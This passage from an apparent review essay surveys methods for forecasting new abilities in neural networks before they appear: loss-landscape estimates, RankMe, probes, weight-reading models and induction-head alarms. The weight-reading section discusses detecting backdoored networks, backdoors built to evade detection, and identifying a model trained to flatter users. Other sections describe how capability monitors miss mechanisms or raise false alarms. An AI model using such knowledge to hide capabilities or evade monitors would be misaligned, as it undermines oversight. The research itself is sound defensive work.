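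According to Barez and colleagues, the heads' curves separated during training, and heads with the same function ended up with similar curves. The comparison also revealed a previously undocumented group of heads that memorise common sequences of tokens, including sequences with other tokens in between. This is probably the best evidence that the approach can find something researchers had not named, although they were studying a small model with all its checkpoints available. Barez and colleagues add that these refined estimates require a lot of computation, and that researchers have demonstrated them only on toy models.

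The group behind the method has tried to move beyond such models. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland said that the research organisation Timaeus wanted to take these tools to frontier models as quickly as possible. Timaeus wrote in its review of 2024 that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, and that this had removed its main worries about whether they were practical. Newer work such as *Towards Spectroscopy*, by Gordon, Murfet and colleagues, uses the same kind of sampling for a different purpose. It makes a token slightly more common in the data, measures how each component of the model responds, and groups tokens that produce similar responses. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute had formed a non-profit called Sequent in June 2026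 to develop alignment techniques that inspire more confidence. The organisation, now called Resolution, lists Hoogland and Murfet among its founders.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B to check whether a loss-landscape method measures the right thing in a large model. They chose the skill of closing nested brackets in the right order. They first removed and altered components to identify 26 heads and MLP layers that support the skill. Then they measured the geometry of the loss around all 144 of the model's components and compared the two sets of results.

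With its usual settings, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the sampler was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained model. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this made the estimate depend on the sampler's settings and hardly at all on the loss. Ji and colleagues instead allowed only small changes that kept the predictions nearly the same. The standard sampler's failure casts doubt on the claim that scale is no longer a concern, though it doesn't invalidate the earlier results on small models.

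With the new procedure, changes in each component's total curvature from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in how much the model's predictions depended on that component. The median correlation was 0.51, after allowing for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But the correlation between each component's curvature and the typical trend for the whole model was almost the same, at 0.50, so the curvature reveals little about which component is changing.

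A second measure counts firmly constrained directions, which makes it closer to the LLC. It was more specific, correlating at 0.40 with a component's own effect and 0.13 with the model-wide trend. But among the 26 components that support bracket matching, the correlation was 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger in directions the data had already constrained, so the count did not change. A monitor based on this count could miss an existing mechanism growing more powerful.

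All these correlations concern changes between the same two checkpoints, so they don't show whether the geometry changes first. Bracket matching was also a poor test of early warning, because Pythia-1B learned it gradually and reached only 59.5 per cent accuracy. On artificial strings of brackets, an LLC estimate ranked the finished model's components in roughly the same order as the effect of removing them did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

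## Probes and representation geometry before a task is learned

Measuring a model's activations takes much less compute than measuring the LLC. Researchers run examples through the model, record its activations, and then either measure how many directions the activations spread over or train a probe to find out what information they contain. Billa (2026) did both in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* and reports that a model's activations reorganise before it learns any hard task. This order of events is well supported, but the reorganisation would be a poor warning of a new capability.

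### Counting directions with RankMe

Billa trained six transformers, with between 405,000 and 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. The models had to copy, reverse and sort short sequences, compare two numbers, find the parity of a string of bits, add, multiply, and find remainders. Each task had three levels of difficulty, which gives 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa counted a combination as learned when accuracy was at least 50 per cent for three checkpoints in a row. The models learned 142 of the 144.

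To measure the spread of activations for one task, Billa ran 200 examples through the model and arranged the final layer's activations in a table. Any such table has a set of singular values, which describe how far the activations extend along each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by the total gives shares p that add up to 1. RankMe is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

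RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ)

Suppose there are two examples, with activations (3, 0) and (0, 1). The singular values are 3 and 1, so their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy of these shares is 0.562, and RankMe is exp(0.562), or about 1.75. If the second example were (0, 3), the shares would be equal and RankMe would be 2. If both examples lay on the same line through the origin, RankMe would be 1. RankMe is therefore a rough count of the directions that the activations spread along.

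### Collapse, recovery and learning

RankMe fell sharply for every task in every model during the first 200 to 1,000 training steps, then recovered. For remainders it fell to about 2 at every model size, which fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that networks place numbers on circles, since a circle occupies two dimensions. For multiplication the lowest value was higher in larger models. RankMe fell most in the layers nearest the output, perhaps because the training signal reaches them most directly.

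Models learned some tasks during the collapse and others long afterwards. For the middle level of difficulty, these are the steps at which three of the models learned five of the tasks:

| Task | 405,000 parameters | 25 million | 151 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 700 | 600 | 400 |
| Sorting | 1,100 | 700 | 500 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| Remainders | 6,500 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
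| Multiplication | 6,900 | 4,100 | 3,400 |

Billa classes addition, remainders and multiplication as hard. In all six models, RankMe reached its lowest point before the model learned these tasks. The same happened in all 54 cases when Billa repeated the training from three random seeds. A separate count in the same paper gives 89 per cent for two of the larger models, perhaps because it includes the easiest versions of the tasks. The larger models learned easy tasks while RankMe was still falling, so its low point gave no advance warning of them.

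On the smallest model, Billa compared RankMe with four other measures. Two of them, one based on curvature and the other on the variety of the gradients, also changed before every hard task but fluctuated too much to be practical. A third changed too late for most tasks. The fourth, the LLC, peaked at around step 400 and then declined steadily, without a distinct event that Billa could count as a precursor.

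The same collapse and partial recovery appeared in three Pythia language models within the first few hundred steps of training. Billa found no early warning on the first seven tests, which were easy for the larger models. Billa then screened seven more and found one that Pythia-2.8B learned late, a logical deduction task that requires working out the order of several items. The model's accuracy was zero up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000, the end of training. RankMe on these prompts had reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Billa estimates that this recovery came about 49,000 steps before the new ability.

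### What an early collapse can predict

The collapse is over within about 1,000 steps, before the models learn the hard tasks, so its perfect record on those tasks is almost automatic. The record is also nearly guaranteed by definition, because Billa sorted the tasks into easy and hard largely by when the models learned them. The LLC's peak at step 400 also came before the smallest model learned any of its hard tasks, and would have had the same perfect record if Billa had counted it as an event.

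The lead of 49,000 steps is less useful than it sounds. It seems to run from step 1,000 to step 50,000, when accuracy was only 24 per cent. Accuracy could have started to rise at any time after step 10,000, so the true lead may be much shorter. More importantly, a developer who saw RankMe recover at step 1,000 could not have told whether the model would learn the task at step 2,000, at step 143,000 or never. The lowest value of RankMe separated easy tasks from hard ones quite well, but within either group it predicted the order of learning no better than chance.

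The collapse also occurred in models that never learned the task. In Pythia-410M, RankMe on the logical deduction prompts collapsed at the same step as in the larger model and to a similar value (6.8, compared with 7.8 in the larger model). But Pythia-410M's accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and then fell to 4 per cent, so the collapse was a false alarm by Billa's usual standard of 50 per cent. RankMe for multiplication also collapsed in the smallest of the six transformers, which never learned to multiply two-digit numbers. Billa's success rate excludes this case because it covers only tasks that a model eventually learned, so it can't reveal false alarms.

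The order of events also depends on how one measures behaviour, a point in dispute for emergent abilities generally. Billa tried dating each ability by when the log-probability the model gave the right answer had made a set fraction of its total improvement. With the fraction set at half, RankMe reached its lowest point before that date in every hard case in the smallest model, but in only 22 per cent of hard cases in the 85-million-parameter model. With the fraction set at a quarter, it never did. Accuracy at these dates was no more than 15 per cent, so Billa reasonably says that the model could not yet do the task. Some of the early improvement may also come from learning what an answer looks like. Still, log-probability is a behavioural measure, and someone watching it would have seen a change at least as early as someone watching RankMe.

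It also isn't clear that the collapse helps cause the learning. Billa froze one of the smallest model's two layers for the first 1,000 steps. In one run, the model learned three-digit addition 14,000 steps later with the output layer frozen, but 8,000 steps earlier with the input layer frozen. With a different random seed, freezing either layer delayed the learning.

The pattern carries over well between model sizes. When Billa ranked the seven Pythia tests by RankMe, the ranking in the 160-million-parameter model closely matched the one in Pythia-2.8B at 71 of 72 checkpoints. A developer could therefore use a small model to predict the geometry of a much larger one. But the ranking may partly reflect how varied the prompts in each test are, and the geometry gives little indication of which abilities will follow.

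### Reading answers from a model that still gets them wrong

RankMe shows that activations are changing, while a probe can show what they contain. At each checkpoint, Billa trained a simple linear classifier to predict the next character of the right answer from the final layer's activations. These are some of the results for the smallest model, at the last checkpoint before it learned each task:

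| Task | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0% | 81% |
| Comparing | 49% | 94% |
| Addition | 43% | 75% |
| Remainders | 46% | 79% |

Billa scored the probe one character at a time, whereas the model had to get the whole answer right, which exaggerates the gap between their scores. If the probe's errors were independent, one that got 75 per cent of characters right would get about 42 per cent of three-digit sums completely right, almost the same as the model's 43 per cent. The equivalent figure for copying five characters is about 35 per cent, which still leaves a real gap. These results also come from a single checkpoint just 100 steps before the task counted as learned, so they show only a short lead.

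Some probes also did well on untrained models, especially on the comparison task. A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, and when there are only a few possible outputs, the probe can learn the task from that information. The answer in the comparison task is always "LESS", "EQUAL" or "GREATER", spelt out letter by letter, so a probe's score also includes letters that follow automatically from the first one.

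Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe does itself. Researchers train a second probe on a control task, in which the labels are arbitrary. They might, for example, give every word in the vocabulary a random category and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. The model can't have learned these categories, so any success must come from the probe's own ability to memorise. The useful figure is then

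selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scored 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on the control would have a selectivity of only 5 points. Hewitt and Liang found that on one of their tasks, identifying parts of speech, simple linear probes were more selective than more powerful probes with similar accuracy.

A good control must rule out the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it recover the right answer when it had to reply directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, and all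 50 real probes tested this way outperformed their controls.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. Later layers may not use it, or the model may be unable to turn it into an answer. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, used stricter controls to look for information about answers that a model could not yet give. The model had 30 million parameters and answered questions about an invented world by following a chain of relations. At one point in training, an internal measure designed to respond to a question's content reached 93.25, compared with a control baseline of 88.5 and a threshold of 89.5 that Lam-Muir had set in advance. The model's accuracy on new two-step questions was then 0.025, the rate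 expected from guessing among the 40 possible answers. The internal measure had therefore passed its threshold while behaviour was still at chance, but the margin was modest, and Lam-Muir does not treat this point as the date at which the model acquired any mechanism.

Lam-Muir also trained probes to predict the answers to questions that the model had not yet got right. When the questions were in English-like sentences, the probes were right 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for an untrained model and 4.8 per cent for a baseline that used only how common each answer was. In a model trained on symbols instead of sentences, the best probes reached 10.2 per cent, against 4.6 per cent for both controls. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, but probes this weak would be of little use for predicting that a model was about to gain an ability.

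Lam-Muir found that plotting the probes' accuracy over training to see when it rises would be misleading. The probes were tested only on questions the model still got wrong, so questions dropped out of the test as the model learned to answer them. A change in the curve might then come from the model's activations or from the changing set of questions. A fair comparison would need the model to keep getting the same questions wrong across several checkpoints, with at least two questions for each of the 40 answers. No such set existed, even for two consecutive checkpoints.

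This is unfortunate because the same model improved abruptly. It took 13,055 epochs to learn three-step questions in sentences, and then only 8 more to learn four-step questions. During those 13,055 epochs, it never answered more than 3 of 40 four-step questions correctly, and at the end it answered none. Tests of its answers gave no sign of the coming jump, and nobody knows whether its internals would have.

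### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Changing a model's activations can provide stronger evidence than a probe because it shows whether the model can produce the right output. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded from about step 8,000 and the others never did. But when Park and colleagues adjusted the parts of the model's internal representation that stood for concepts such as "blue", all five runs succeeded from about step 6,000.

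Another experiment by Park and colleagues helps explain the delay. They took the prompt-processing component of a finished model and put it into earlier checkpoints from the same run. These checkpoints could then draw small blue circles from an ordinary prompt, again from about step 6,000. The model had apparently already learned to vary size and colour separately, and spent the remaining steps learning to connect the prompt to that ability. None of the methods worked before step 6,000, so the hidden ability appeared suddenly too, unlike the circuit in Nanda and colleagues' grokking network, which formed gradually.

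The delay can be much longer, and may be permanent. Park and colleagues also trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included no women wearing hats. Changing the model's activations began to produce images of women wearing hats at around step 500,000, but ordinary prompts for them still failed after 2 million steps.

However, researchers could sometimes find a hidden ability without access to the internals. In the experiment with circles, the prompt gave the colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue. Exaggerating the request, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), worked as early in training as changing the activations did. Park and colleagues could also see the moment of change by plotting the accuracy of colour and size separately, though the loss and overall accuracy didn't show it. This plot was also a behavioural measure, since it was based on the generated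 pictures. Both methods required them to know which concepts to test.

The training data partly indicated when a model would learn a concept. Models learned a concept sooner when it changed the pixels more, for instance when the shades of red and blue were more different. Vague descriptions slowed learning. When Park and colleagues removed the colour word from half of the prompts for one type of picture, three of five runs still failed on ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated prompts worked from about step 1,000.

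### Predicting abilities from weights alone

Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped that researchers could find latent abilities of this kind without prompts, by predicting what a model can do from its weights. Researchers have made some progress with fully trained networks, mostly very small ones. Predicting what a partly trained network will learn next is harder, and researchers have not attempted it in the main studies that make predictions from weights.

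Simple statistics of a network's weights can predict how well it performs. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes earlier work that used such statistics to predict the accuracy of small networks and explained at least 98 per cent of the variation. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes WeightWatcher, a tool that uses the spectra of weight matrices to predict how well networks generalise, without test data. Both methods predict performance on a task that somebody has already specified, and they don't reveal which other tasks the network can do.

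Kabra and colleagues went further by training a language model to answer questions about the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. They trained it on networks with harmless faults, then tested whether it could detect backdoors, which it had never seen. The 2021 agenda called for this kind of validation. For one common type of backdoor, the language model rated a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one 93 per cent of the time. Across four types, including some designed to evade detection, this fell to 81 per cent. A hand-made statistic was slightly better on the common type but worse than guessing when the backdoor was faint.

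Kabra and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can use cryptography to build a backdoor that no efficient method could trigger. Detecting such backdoors from the weights remains a goal for future work. Their reader responds to statistical traces of a backdoor but does not identify how it works. At the setting that caught 94 per cent of backdoors, it also flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. Giving a language model all the weights of another network becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

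In November 2026, MIT researchers Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose model could read weights with no special training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small networks that played video games, and it named the right game for each without using any tools. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replied that this was easier than it looked. The inputs corresponded to squares on the screen and had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", so three lines of code could draw a map of where each network was looking. A person could recognise most of the games from these maps.

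Tests with better controls gave mixed results. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and new networks. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. It named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts and found a copying head in all 15 attempts on small language models. But when asked what language those models had learned, it answered "English" every time, although only one of the three had been trained on English and the others on Python code and romanised Japanese. In *Mixed Signals* (2026), which used networks trained on brain and heart recordings, the best score for identifying a network's task was 0.33, hardly better than the same model's 0.29 on untrained networks. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) found no case in which a language model learned something from trained weights that a simple statistic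 missed.

Even among tiny networks, larger ones seem harder to read. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that GPT-6 Astra could reliably read networks with 353 weights but did worse on those with 3,457. Some properties of larger models may be easier to find. Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, researchers had trained to flatter its users. Claude succeeded in all six attempts at a similar task, though Kundu also gave it the model's vocabulary and each token's vector.

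In Takehi and colleagues' most impressive experiment, Astra raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent on a mathematics benchmark. The original score was low largely because the model kept repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the model's activations and changed 0.016 per cent of the weights. The model could evidently do much more mathematics than its original score suggested, but Astra did not discover this from the weights alone. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) points out that the edits to larger models relied on code and repeated evaluation, and that Qwen's documentation already warned about this repetition. Kundu achieved a similar improvement with Claude, from 6.7 per cent to between 51.4 and 58.1 per cent, by changing only how the model chooses its output tokens. About a third of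 that gain came from making the choice more random, which a user can do with an ordinary sampling setting.

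## Forecasting induction heads in advance and scoring the forecasts

Most of the evidence described so far is retrospective. Barez and colleagues said the same of the whole field in November 2026, and they would not rely on any early-warning signal until someone had tested it prospectively. They cite some work that forecasts which texts a model will memorise, but they call forecasting underdeveloped for the broader changes in ability that matter to safety.

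Howe had tried to forecast one of the best-understood abilities in language models a few months earlier. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tests whether the formation of a previous-token head, the first half of the induction mechanism, predicts when a particular model will learn to copy from repeated text. Some of the forecasts were very accurate, and Howe also describes in detail where the method failed.

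### Thirty similar runs and fifteen blocked ones

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random parts of training. Each token in this language depends on the one before it, and sequences also repeat earlier passages at varying distances. The distances vary because, in an early version, models could predict the repeats from position alone.

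Copying advantage is a behavioural measure of how much better a model predicts random tokens when they repeat. The ability counted as present when this advantage reached 2 nats (the units of the loss) at two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats means that the model gives the right token about 7.4 times as much probability when the tokens repeat. The alarm used an internal measure, and went off when a head in the first layer had a previous-token score of at least 0.10, meaning it gave roughly a tenth of its attention to the previous token.

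In another 15 runs, the models could not gain the ability, so any alarm would be false. Ten of these runs used the same language without repetition, so the models had nothing to copy, and five used one-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads.

### Accuracy and lead time

The 30 models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Their alarms went off in nearly the same order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.977. The formula is

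ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a run's places in the two orderings and n is the number of runs. With 30 runs, a correlation of 0.977 means that a run's two places typically differ by about two. The median lead was 975 steps, and every lead was between 825 and 1,125. That is about 15 per cent of the training up to the point where the ability appeared.

Howe also searched for the training-loss threshold that worked best on these same runs, and it ranked them equally well, with a correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case the loss crossed the threshold 25 steps after the ability had appeared. A developer relying on it would have had almost no time to prepare. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone and reports this as a mistake, because a signal can rank runs perfectly without giving any warning.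 Copying also improved a little before the main jump, but the timing of this early improvement was unrelated to the timing of the jump (ρ = −0.03).

The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 blocked runs. In the ten without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061. This surprised Howe, who had predicted that previous-token heads would form in those runs anyway and cause false alarms. In such a simple language, a model can predict the next token from the current one alone, so attending to the previous token helps only when there are repeats.

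The runs all took a similar time to learn to copy, which limits how much the alarm could add. The slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, barely above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set in advance. Anyone who had seen these 30 runs could have predicted, before training another, that it would learn to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm narrows that window from 1,750 steps to 300. Aoyama and colleagues, whose equation uses batch size and context length to predict when induction heads form, also found little variation on ordinary text when they trained six set-ups with three seeds each. So a developer can know roughly when induction heads will form before training starts, and the internal signal refines that estimate as the time approaches.

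### Blind tests

Howe turned the alarm into a forecast by using 15 of the runs to measure how far the event was from 975 steps after the alarm. He wanted an interval that would contain 90 per cent of new events. With only 15 runs, the standard method (split-conformal prediction) sets the width by the largest error among them. The resulting interval, 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, contained the event in all of the other 15 runs, though Howe doesn't count this as a blind test.

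The blind tests came next. In each, Howe scored a publicly recorded rule on new models with settings the rule had never met.

| What was new | Forecast interval | Events inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| Different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

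The median leads in the first two tests were 1,012 and about 988 steps, and none of the blocked runs trained alongside them triggered an alarm. Howe had set the pass mark for the first test at only 7 of 10, expecting the fixed lead of 975 steps to be the weak point.

These are real forecasts, but the only public record of them is a set of time-stamped entries in Howe's own code repository. No independent registry has a copy.

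### A language built to cause false alarms

Howe then designed a language to defeat the alarm. Each next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so attending to the previous token is useful even if nothing repeats. Two earlier designs had failed. One language was impossible to learn, so previous-token heads brought no benefit, and the other was so rich that models ran out of training time before they learned to copy.

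In the final version, the alarm was false in all 10 blocked runs. It went off between steps 650 and 4,400, when a previous-token head formed to help with ordinary prediction, but the models never learned to copy. Howe had predicted this failure. It is serious because human languages are surely more like this language than the first. In English, the last two words usually predict the next word much better than the last word alone.

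A combined alarm, which Howe had specified before the test, worked in both languages. It goes off only when the previous-token score and the small early improvement in copying are present at the same evaluation. The behavioural signal alone had also caused false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combined alarm caused no false alarms, ranked the 10 successful runs in exactly the right order, and had a median lead of 1,900 steps.

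It isn't clear how much of that warning came from inside the model. The combined alarm goes off only once both signals have appeared. In the blocked runs, the previous-token head had always formed by step 4,400, but Howe's other figures imply that the combined alarm typically went off after step 5,000. The behavioural signal therefore probably came later and determined when the alarm went off. If so, the internal signal mainly helped by preventing false alarms from the behavioural one.

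Counting every test, the combined alarm stayed silent in all 33 blocked runs. That is a small number for establishing a false-alarm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 33 runs is

(1 − p)³³

which drops below 5 per cent only when p is above about 9 per cent. A true rate of several per cent would therefore fit these results, and the runs cover only a few artificial languages.

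### From a fixed lead to a ratio

Predicting the event a fixed number of steps after the alarm failed when Howe changed the pace of training. The gap between alarm and event became 2.27 times as long when the learning rate was halved, and 2.35 times as long when the batch size was halved. A gap of 975 steps would grow to about 2,200 or 2,300, far outside the forecast interval. The first two blind tests had succeeded partly because their changes happened not to affect how quickly the models learned.

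Howe then looked back over 80 runs and found that the alarm tended to come at a similar fraction of the time to the event. The median was 0.843, with a range from 0.739 to 0.898. This gives a new rule:

event step ≈ alarm step / 0.843 ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

Suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,000. The rule predicts that the model will learn to copy at about step 5,950, with an interval from 1.11 × 5,000 = 5,550 to 1.36 × 5,000 = 6,800. In a slower run with an alarm at step 12,000, the prediction is step 14,280, with an interval from 13,320 to 16,320. The old rule would predict this between steps 12,825 and 13,125, which is much too early if the ratio holds.

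Howe had found the ratio in finished runs, so it still had to be tested blind. In that test, the third in the table, all five events fell inside the interval. The test was easier than the first two because the interval was wider. For an alarm at step 5,000, it spans 1,250 steps, compared with 300 under the old rule, and it covers almost the whole range of ratios seen in the 80 earlier runs. The five new ratios fell between 1.160 and 1.226, a much narrower range than the interval allowed, which is more impressive than the score of 5 out of 5.

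Nobody knows why the fraction is about 0.84, or whether it would be the same for another ability. Howe's tentative explanation is that the different things a model could learn compete to shape its weights, which delays the ability and lengthens the gap in proportion.

A fixed fraction also means little warning of abilities that appear early in training. Pythia models learn to copy less than 1 per cent of the way through training. If the same ratio applied to them, the alarm would come only about 0.1 per cent of the full run before the ability appeared.

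### Monitors that failed in the grokking benchmark

Howe had developed this way of scoring forecasts on 466 training runs of networks that grok, some learning modular arithmetic and others classifying handwritten digits. Experimental changes to training had altered the time to grokking by a factor of up to about 100. One type of change held the overall size of the weights at a chosen level. Another added a term to the training objective that made the network represent certain inputs similarly.

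*What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), a companion paper by the same author, shows how strongly the second type can affect the outcome. All 15 networks grokked, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times, when the added term grouped a + b with b + a, but only 1 of 15 did when it grouped pairs of numbers by a pattern unrelated to the task. Networks like the 14 that did not grok are useful for testing a monitor because they can become well organised internally without learning to add.

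Forecasting worked well when the training set-up was familiar. A monitor that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning, or 60 per cent of the delay before generalisation, with no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. In new runs with predictions recorded beforehand, the median lead was 18,000 steps.

The monitors did much worse when Howe fitted them to ordinary runs and then applied them to runs with altered training. A monitor based only on weight size had a median lead of zero. The combined monitor also failed, because the alterations disturbed the measurements that had kept its false alarms down. A simple probe of the network's representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms when blocked networks resembled successful ones.

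Knowledge of the mechanism helped here. Howe paired the probe with a condition on the size of the weights, taking the limits from earlier experiments on what makes grokking possible instead of fitting them to the new data. This version gave 12,400 steps of warning under the altered training and missed no events. However, thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work for digits, or vice versa.

For one set of arithmetic runs, Howe found no monitor that could keep false alarms to 5 per cent. The blocked networks in this set had the complete internal structure but could not generalise, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before grokking.

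The most disappointing failure was the label-free spectral indicator. It had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in the confirmation test it raised false alarms on new blocked runs. It was mainly detecting whether Howe had altered the training, not whether the network was about to grok. A monitor for unforeseen abilities would also have to work without labels, so this failure matters more for the 2021 hope than the success with induction heads does.

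### The order of events in Pythia and OLMo

Howe also examined public checkpoints of larger models trained by others. In five Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, the previous-token head formed first. After 1.07 billion tokens, its score was already 0.37, about ten times the baseline, while the copying advantage was only 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage had risen to 9.7 nats.

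The alarm came one to eight checkpoints before the best loss threshold in four of the five models. The longest lead looks doubtful because Pythia's earliest checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Eight checkpoints before the jump, the model would have trained for only about four steps, and a head that set off the alarm then had probably not learned anything yet.

All five models learned to copy between the same two checkpoints, as Aoyama and colleagues' equation would suggest for models with the same batch size and context length, so they provide no test of whether the alarm predicts differences between runs. Forecasting when induction will appear also doesn't establish whether it will last. The smallest model's best induction score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

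For the two generations of OLMo, models from the research institute AllenAI, Howe fixed the thresholds and predictions before measuring anything. The order was the same:

| Model | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copying advantage | Ability present by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

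The apparent lead of 20 billion tokens in OLMo 2 is only an upper limit, because the ability may have appeared at any time between these two measurements.

Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because they thought its first public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after induction heads had formed. Howe's measurements suggest the heads formed later, but Aoyama and colleagues date formation to when a head's score starts to rise, while Howe dates it to when strong copying appears in the model's output. Xu found the first induction heads in a version of OLMo 1B at about 10 billion tokens, which is closer to Howe's date.

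The order also depends heavily on what one counts in Xu's figures. In the same model, the number of heads attending strongly to the previous token did not reach 30 until 117 billion tokens, long after induction. This doesn't contradict Howe, whose alarm needs only one such head, but a developer who waited for 30 would have had no advance warning.

### How much the precursor explains

The previous-token head is part of the induction mechanism, so a forecast based on it detects an ability that is already partly built. This is a legitimate way to get a warning, but it depends on earlier researchers having understood the mechanism and identified which component to watch.

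The correlation also does not prove that the ability appears late because this head forms late. Singh and colleagues gave a two-layer network perfect previous-token attention from the start of training, and the ability still appeared in a sudden jump with a similar profile. When they also supplied the information that the head would have copied, the jump still occurred, but it took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. The other parts of the mechanism clearly take time to develop too.

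The previous-token head does not always form before induction, since previous-token attention forms last in Muşat and colleagues' simplified model. Developers would have to check the order for their own architecture and data before relying on the alarm.

No direct replication of Howe's experiment or published reply to it seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) offers the closest support. It also uses the previous-token head to predict when induction will appear, and all its constants were fixed before any of the test models had been measured. Its predictions for six models were all within 25 per cent of the actual time, with a median error of 5 per cent. A simpler version used a single attention score from step 512, when the models had completed 0.36 per cent of training and could not yet copy. Its median error was 12.8 per cent.

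That is encouraging, particularly because the early reading came before the ability appeared in every case. But an error of up to 25 per cent is a fairly lenient standard, because the models' batch size and context length already largely determine the date. A direct test of whether the head causes the later change was inconclusive because the models had redundant previous-token heads.

So far, the evidence for forecasts of this kind comes mainly from one author's work on one ability. Howe trained 118 language models for this work on a single consumer graphics card, and the models used to test the forecasts had at most two layers. Howe carefully reports failed predictions, which makes the results more believable, but they still cover only a narrow range of models and tasks.

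### What separates this from frontier models

Howe's scoring method can test a proposed precursor, but for most abilities of concern, someone would first have to find one by studying the mechanism.

Frontier developers also lack comparison runs for calibration and for measuring false alarms. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs by removing the data that an ability needs or changing the architecture to prevent it, and considers this the most useful idea to carry over to larger models. Blocking copying is easy because the experimenter can remove repetition from the text. For an ability such as long-term planning, it is much harder to identify which data to remove, and removing it might damage many other abilities.

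Changes to the training recipe are another problem. The ratio still worked with a new learning rate, but Howe recommends retesting a monitor after any change that could alter the pace of learning, and warns that the ratio itself may differ between architectures and abilities. Howe advises developers to combine an internal signal with an early behavioural one, include blocked runs in which the precursor is useful for something else, and measure the ratio on a group of their own runs. Training such a group at frontier scale would be prohibitively expensive, so developers would have to calibrate on small models and hope that the ratio held for large ones, which Howe's experiments did not test.

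## Forecasting new abilities from outputs alone

Howe's alarm gave much earlier warning than the best threshold on the training loss, but watching the loss is about the simplest way to forecast new abilities from a model's outputs. Researchers have developed better methods since 2022, partly because of a dispute about whether new abilities appear suddenly. A fair test of an internal signal compares it with these methods as well as with a crude pass-or-fail score.

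### Abrupt abilities and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of examples. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected the larger ones to fail too. Results on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, followed a similar pattern. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any major change of architecture.

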